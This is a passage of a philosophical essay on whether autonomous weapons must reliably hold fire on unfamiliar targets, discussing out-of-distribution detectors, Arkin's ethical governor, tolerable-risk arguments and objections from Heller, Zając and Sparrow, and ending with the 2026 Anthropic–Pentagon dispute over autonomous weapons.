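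Armies don't hold soldiers to that standard, and they generally excuse unforeseeable errors by soldiers who did their best. Devitt expects people to demand far more of a machine because the same error can recur in hundreds or thousands of copies. This is a good reason for a stricter standard. A gunner who mistakes a harvester for a tank makes one error, but 1,000 munitions with the same software could repeat it across a region until somebody notices. Still, no soldier could be certain on every shot, so the first premise is plausible only if "justified" means well supported.

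The argument also depends on whose belief has to be justified. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that rifles and bombs don't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and that the law places this duty on the people who use them. On that view, the first premise is about the belief of the commander who launches the munition. A commander can have a justified belief about everything in an area without examining each object in it, so the choice of area can sometimes substitute for a detector.

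### Reliability without self-knowledge

The second premise conflicts with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. A thermometer reading is good evidence of the temperature even though the thermometer cannot check itself. Similarly, the munition might identify snow-covered tanks correctly 95% of the time without having trained on snow. Its labels would then come from a reliable process even if it had no detector.

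Until testers establish that the process is reliable in snow, the commander is only guessing. After that, the commander has a justification without needing a detector. The second premise therefore holds only for objects and conditions in which nobody has evidence that the weapon works. This is narrower than the original wording, but it covers the harvester and any vehicle that entered service last month.

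Devitt also uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which is skill at getting the right answer, and reflective knowledge, which adds an understanding of where the answer came from and how far to trust it. Devitt wants lethal targeting to have both reflective knowledge and appropriate human input. An OOD detector provides a crude version of part of reflective knowledge by measuring how far an image is from the training images.

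However, the detector has blind spots too. If any undetected ignorance destroyed the justification for an attack, an imperfect detector would not restore it, and neither would a second detector that checked the first. People don't have perfect self-knowledge either. The premise is more reasonable if it requires only that undetected mistakes be rare enough, which is a question of measured performance. Detectors that accept about half of the hardest lookalike images perform far too poorly to justify an attack by themselves.

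Some reasons to abstain are much easier to build a system to recognize than others. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target through its own camera, a human operator and other intelligence. If it loses communications, the camera alone may not be enough to justify the identification, and the drone may have to withdraw. Software can detect a lost radio link far more reliably than it can detect an unfamiliar vehicle.

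### Arkin on robots that can afford to wait

The roboticist Arkin (2015) argues that machines could eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do, partly because they don't need to shoot to protect themselves. A soldier who sees a figure holding something may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait or move closer instead, even at the risk of being shot. Arkin wants designers to consider machines that decide when not to fire, with "First do no harm" as their starting point.

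This removes one reason for shooting despite doubt, but it helps only if the system registers the doubt. Arkin's claim concerns cases in which the identification is uncertain. If a classifier gives a harvester a 97% score for "tank", its output shows little uncertainty, and a munition would attack the harvester despite having no fear. The argument is also much weaker for a gun that defends a crewed ship.

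Arkin recommends autonomous weapons only for specialized missions, such as guarding a perimeter, countering snipers or clearing rooms, and for wars between states instead of counterinsurgency. Soldiers would remain on the battlefield, and people would be able to override the machines. Room clearing seems a poor fit for these limits, because a room may contain civilians, wounded soldiers and almost any kind of object. Arkin favors a moratorium until researchers establish whether the technology can reduce civilian deaths, and would not oppose a ban if it can't.

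### How the ethical governor holds fire

Arkin's best-known design for holding fire is the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. In a 2009 prototype, it sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. The process has five steps:

1. The perception software gives each possible target a class and a certainty, λ. If λ reaches a threshold, τ, that people set before the mission, the system records that it has identified the target.
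2. The governor adds other facts, such as whether the target is inside the permitted zone or near a hospital.
3. It checks the active prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether the mission's rules oblige it to attack. If they don't, it also blocks the attack.
5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that causes the least harm. If the expected harm is still too high for the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.

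The governor lets a proposed lethal action through if it is permissible. Otherwise, it substitutes the null action (not firing) and reports the reason, so that an operator or the planning software can look for an alternative.

Arkin's team demonstrated the prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although it might have killed the people in the taxi.

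In both scenarios the drone had already identified the enemy correctly. The design depends on this, and the team acknowledged that accurate identification with a measure of uncertainty was a major assumption. If the perception software labels the harvester a tank with a score of 0.97 and τ is 0.95, the governor records an identified tank. It finds an instruction to attack tanks and no protected site nearby, so it permits the attack. The weapon then attacks a farmer even though every logical step was valid. Adding a rule against attacking farm vehicles would not help, because the system has recorded the vehicle as a tank.

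Developers could add a prohibition on attacking anything with an OOD score above a limit. The governor would be a sensible place for it because every attack has to pass through there, but the rule would only be as good as the score. The governor itself is most useful in cases an OOD detector isn't designed for. For example, the reason to spare soldiers at a funeral is where they are, and they look much like other soldiers.

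### Tolerable risk and who bears it

Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that an autonomous weapon may be permissible even if it sometimes kills the wrong people. They borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, the reliability that a system ought to achieve. If a bridge meets its required standard but collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, its engineers may not be to blame. Similarly, a weapon's tolerance level might allow it to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

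They set two conditions. The weapon must expose non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology can feasibly make it. The following invented figures show how an OOD detector could matter to each condition:

| Mission | Wrongful deaths expected from human force | From weapon without detector | From weapon with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 10 | 14 | 8 |
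| Edge of a military base | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Empty desert | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Over farmland, the weapon meets the first condition only with the detector. Near the base, the weapon does better than the human force with or without the detector, but the second condition still requires the detector, which saves one more life. In the desert, the detector makes no difference. On this view, abstention has no special moral status and is required only where it lowers the risk.

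But abstention matters more in Simpson and Müller's argument than these totals suggest, because they don't think a lower total is enough to justify imposing a risk. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy reduces everyone's risk to 1 in a million, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another reduces it to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. The second policy leaves only 11 expected deaths, but it seems unfair to the million people whose risk has risen fivefold.

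Simpson and Müller reply that a good autonomous weapon, unlike the second policy, would lower the risk to the enemy's non-combatants. Distribution shift could make that false for some of them. A human gunner with a clear view would rarely confuse a harvester with a tank, so farmers might face more danger from the munition than from soldiers, even if civilians on average faced less. A lower average risk doesn't justify the weapon to the farmers. Reliable abstention on unfamiliar vehicles would remove this concentrated risk, so a principle based on the risk to each person supports it more strongly than a comparison of totals does.

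The comparison also requires a good estimate of the weapon's errors where it will be used. In 2015, Simpson and Müller thought weapons could feasibly distinguish armor from soft-skinned vehicles within a decade, and they named the border of eastern Ukraine as a place where such weapons would likely be permissible. Maven later performed badly in Ukraine. Maven isn't the weapon they imagined, so this doesn't refute them, but it shows how uncertain such estimates can be before anyone has data from where the weapon will be used.

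### Predictable errors

Wood gives perhaps the best counterexample to a general requirement of reliable abstention. In the example, an enemy command center usually has five to ten civilians inside, and its military value is high enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a bomb that kills everyone in the building or send in an armed autonomous drone. The drone recognizes uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so it will probably kill three to five civilians.

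The drone doesn't abstain reliably, yet Wood argues that the law would require the attacker to choose it over the bomb. Critics can object that the bomb kills a janitor incidentally, while the drone singles the janitor out. Wood answers that the drone isn't an agent and only executes a process, and that the attacker, who does act, directs either weapon at the command center. Even if that answer fails, everyone in the building has at least as good a chance of surviving with the drone as with the bomb, so a rule that banned the drone but allowed the bomb would be hard to defend to them.

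The example depends on the attacker knowing the drone's error rate, so somebody must have already discovered the problem with mops and telephones. If the drone had never been tested in an office, the estimate of three to five deaths would be a guess. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that reliability always depends on the task, the environment and the user. A missile that homes in on radar signals will predictably attack a civilian radar if that is the strongest source, and a commander who knows this can avoid using the missile where that would happen. A commander can't plan around an error nobody has found, and abstention is most valuable against such errors.

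Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, considers the gap between what a commander could have known and what actually happens. Suppose the evidence suggests that plan A will kill ten civilians and plan B will kill 100. The commander reasonably chooses A, but A kills 100. The choice was permissible relative to the evidence but not relative to the facts. Chapa argues that military institutions have a duty to narrow this gap beforehand by making deep learning systems easier to understand and teaching commanders when not to rely on them.

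Chapa writes mainly about software that advises commanders, but the duty also applies to a weapon that picks its own targets. Commanders have always had to judge proportionality without knowing exactly where their bombs would fall. During the Second World War, about half of American bombs landed more than 1,200 feet from the target. By the war in Southeast Asia, laser guidance had reduced that distance to 25 feet. These errors cluster around the aim point, so a commander knows roughly which streets are in danger, but a classification error can endanger any vehicle in the munition's search area.

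Education alone will not close this gap, because even a commander who understands softmax perfectly can't work out that a particular classifier confuses harvesters with tanks. Checking reconnaissance images with the OOD detector before launch would be more useful.

### Would a human do better?

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller (2023) accuses critics of comparing machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers are often exhausted, frightened and prejudiced. In laboratory experiments, police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot men who were holding either guns or harmless objects. They mistakenly shot Black suspects more often than white ones. They recognized the objects equally well whether the suspect was Black or white, but they required less certainty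 before shooting a Black suspect.

In effect, the officers had different thresholds for different people. A later study found that pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing made American military cadets more likely to mistake a tool for a gun. A munition has the advantage that its threshold stays where its designers set it, but its scores can still contain biases from the training data.

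Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers do. His evidence for machine recognition is weaker than his evidence about human failings. He supports the claim that machines can recognize uniforms by citing a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into 1,000 categories with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as people. That result does not show how the system would respond to clothing outside its categories.

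People and machines also tend to fail in different situations. Heller describes a soldier who sees children playing with realistic toy guns while their mother watches in fear. He accepts that human understanding can matter there, but argues that an exhausted soldier in battle is likely to misjudge the scene. The same soldier would probably still recognize a harvester in daylight. Whether people or machines are safer depends on how often each kind of situation arises, so a general claim that either is safer is unconvincing.

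Heller's evidence does count against assuming that a human should decide whatever the machine can't. If the only available operator is tired and has a few seconds to look at a blurred picture, the operator may not form a justified belief either. In that case, the precondition argument supports holding fire without referring the decision to the operator.

### Closed airspace, missile defense and trenches

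A confined setting can replace abstention by keeping out the things a weapon might wrongly attack. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (Zając, 2024) gives the example of uncrewed fighters that attack only inside airspace closed to civilian traffic. Every aircraft there is military, and Zając argues that the crew of a modern fighter can surrender in long-range combat only by bailing out, so no one inside an enemy aircraft in the zone is a protected person. The uncrewed fighters don't have to recognize airliners as long as they attack only aircraft in the zone and can identify their own side.

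Confining a weapon to a zone with few civilians can reduce mistakes far more than abstention can. Suppose one in 10,000 of the non-friendly aircraft entering the closed zone is civilian. A fighter that attacked all of them would hit one civilian aircraft per 10,000 encounters. Over farmland where one vehicle in ten is civilian, a munition would have to hold fire on 99.9% of the civilian vehicles to match that rate. No detector in the published tests comes close to that on difficult lookalikes. Even one mistake in 10,000 may be too many in the air, though, because an airliner can carry hundreds of people.

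The substitution replaces the weapon's judgment about an object with a human judgment about a place. The human judgment can also be wrong or out of date. A pilot may stray off course, or a commander may rely on an old map. An old map of Minab, for example, would have shown the school inside a military compound.

Missile defense can still endanger friendly aircraft, although it appears even safer because, as Wood notes, an incoming missile can only be hostile. The system may classify something else as a missile, as a Patriot battery did in 2003 when it shot down a British Tornado. Closing the airspace to civilians doesn't protect friendly aircraft that may share it.

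In his 2024 article, Wood also suggests using autonomous drones to clear an enemy trench, within a short period and a fixed area. He compares this with shelling the trench, since gunners make no new judgment about each shell after firing it. The comparison works for civilians, who are unlikely to be there, but is less convincing for soldiers who surrender. In his 2026 article, Wood argues that an attacker's duty to recognize surrender depends on the information available. A drone's camera a few meters above the trench can show raised hands that a distant gunner can't see, so an attacker using drones has less excuse for ignoring them. The drones therefore still need to recognize surrender, although confining them to the trench removes the need to recognize civilians there.

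Many places can't be confined in this way. A commander who sends the munition over farmland in July can't assume there will be no harvesters. In such a place, the third premise holds and the weapon needs some other safeguard.

### The cost of not firing

Holding fire can also lead to deaths, since a tank that the munition does not attack may shell a town an hour later. Zając stresses that governments have a duty to defend their citizens, and gives Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea as examples of societies whose safety depends on military strength. Giving up a useful weapon would expose them to risk, so anyone who asks them to do so needs a strong reason.

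Zając doesn't think military need can excuse a failure to comply with the laws of war, because those laws already balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns, and appealing to necessity again would count it twice. Supporters of any particular design must therefore show through realistic tests that it complies. Zając suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail. But someone who objects to a weapon on grounds beyond those laws must show that the objection outweighs the loss of military protection.

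The precondition argument can concern either compliance or a further requirement. If a weapon can't distinguish civilian vehicles from tanks in its search area, the argument concerns compliance, and the weapon's supporters have to answer it. If the weapon already complies without a detector, perhaps because of where it operates, requiring reliable abstention as well needs its own justification. That requirement is also less restrictive than a ban, since the army could still use the weapon in familiar conditions or send a soldier to deal with unfamiliar ones.

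How much weight to give the harm from holding fire depends partly on who suffers it. Chow's rule accounts for this harm but doesn't settle how much a soldier's safety should weigh against a foreign civilian's. Some philosophers believe soldiers may increase the danger to enemy civilians to reduce the danger to themselves. Simpson and Müller reject this view but note that, if it were correct, it could justify some weapons that are more dangerous to civilians than an all-human force. Anyone who accepts it will also tolerate a lower confidence threshold for firing. The disagreement matters less when holding fire endangers only a machine.

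### When a safeguard encourages wider use

A detector may make each mission safer and still lead to more civilian deaths if it reassures commanders enough that they use the weapon more often. Suppose a weapon without a detector kills an average of one civilian per mission, and its commander uses it ten times. Adding a detector halves the rate, but the commander then uses the weapon 30 times. The expected number of civilian deaths rises from 10 to 15. If the extra missions replace more dangerous bombing, civilians may still be better off overall. If nobody would otherwise have made these attacks, the detector has contributed to the additional deaths.

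A similar concern is that autonomous weapons may make it easier for democracies to start wars by reducing military casualties. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, and adds that fewer civilian casualties could have the same effect. He also regards it as an objection to modern warfare in general, because most new weapons of the past century have made war easier in this way. Zając replies that casualties aren't the only thing that restrains governments, and that some uses of force protect victims of aggression.

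None of them estimates the size of the effect, and an OOD detector would probably account for only a small part of it. The danger within a war is easier to limit. An authority could approve the weapon only for conditions in which testers measured its mistakes, so adding a detector wouldn't automatically permit the weapon's use in villages.

### Sparrow's objection from respect

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises an objection that would apply even to a weapon that never attacked a civilian. Simpson and Müller trace it to Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at that person as a subject. Killing in war should therefore express an attitude toward the person, and not only toward the situation. A munition that correctly recognizes a tank in perfect conditions may still kill the crew without anyone having them in mind. OOD detection cannot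 resolve this objection, which applies to correct strikes as well as mistaken ones.

Simpson and Müller reply that conventions help determine what counts as disrespect, and that people will get used to robots as they got used to artillery. This is only partly convincing, since people can get used to things that are wrong. The comparison with artillery is stronger, because gunners rarely know who they are killing, so anyone who accepts artillery needs to explain why an autonomous munition is worse. Heller adds that a human still decides to kill by choosing what kinds of target the machine will attack. Zając argues that obeying the laws of war already respects enemy soldiers as far as combat allows, and that critics have not identified a further duty that the weapon violates.

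Sparrow accepts that there would be a strong case for autonomous weapons if they killed fewer non-combatants than human troops would, whatever other ethical concerns remained. That leaves a conflict between respect and saving lives, and better detection can affect only the number of lives saved. The objection about respect doesn't apply when a ship's gun destroys a missile, because nobody is inside it.

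### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Reliable abstention isn't sufficient to make an autonomous weapon permissible. A munition that held fire on every unfamiliar object could still attack a captured tank driven by friendly troops, or a familiar enemy tank parked beside a crowded shelter. Reliable abstention also wouldn't answer Sparrow's objection. Simpson and Müller likewise say that a weapon could meet both of their conditions and still be wrong to use for other reasons.

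Reliable abstention is also not necessary everywhere. In well-enforced closed airspace, the commander can have a justified belief about the targets without it. In Wood's command center example, requiring it would lead to a more destructive attack. Both cases depend on somebody having good evidence about what is present or how the weapon fails.

Without that evidence, the precondition argument succeeds. A weapon acting alone has to abstain reliably in the place where it is used if protected people or objects are likely to be present, some of them may be unlike anything in the tests, and no boundary, schedule or simpler sensor can exclude them. If it can't, a human who can identify the target should decide, or nobody should attack. Reliable abstention is therefore a necessary condition for autonomy in places such as towns and working farmland.

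A weaker detector can still help. Near the military base in the invented example, it saves a life, even though the weapon would already have been safer than soldiers without the detector. An army that can install one at reasonable cost should do so, as it should take any other feasible precaution. But such a precaution doesn't by itself make an impermissible weapon acceptable.

### Who may set acceptable risk

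An engineer can measure how often the munition attacks harvesters but has no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable. Simpson and Müller give that decision to a public authority, because the people at risk haven't consented and can't inspect the weapon. The authority sets the tolerance level and licenses the design after testing. Engineers are responsible for meeting the level, and commanders for staying within the approved conditions. If the authority fails to regulate, it shares the blame for the deaths that follow.

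This arrangement also answers another of Sparrow's arguments, that nobody could fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. Simpson and Müller compare such a weapon to a learner driver. Someone who hands a learner the keys and leaves is negligent, and the learner's partial skill is no excuse. A commander who sends a munition over busy farmland, knowing it can't recognize when a vehicle is unfamiliar, is responsible in much the same way.

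The question of who gets to make these decisions came up in a February 2026 dispute, in which Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that current frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough" for this. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but wrote that the guardrails they needed "don't exist today". He said that the company had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted.

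The department wanted permission to use the models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. In his statement, however, Amodei accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The statement is limited evidence about reliability. It gives no error rates and concerns general-purpose models, which differ from a small classifier trained to recognize vehicles. It is also about ten months old, and the models have improved since. But it comes from a developer that knew its models well and was risking government business by refusing.

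Simpson and Müller's division of roles suggests that the company and the government were each partly right. A company shouldn't set a country's military policy, but it can refuse to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe, as an engineer can refuse to certify a bridge. The government can decide how much risk to accept, but its decision doesn't make the model more reliable. The standard of "any lawful purpose" doesn't settle the level of risk, because the law sets no acceptable error rate.

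Another problem with leaving the decision to the government that uses the weapon is that the farmers under the munition usually live in another country and can't vote for or against the officials who approved it. Simpson and Müller want international organizations to hold states to account for how they deploy such weapons. But a state that wants to use the weapons can block binding rules within the CCW.
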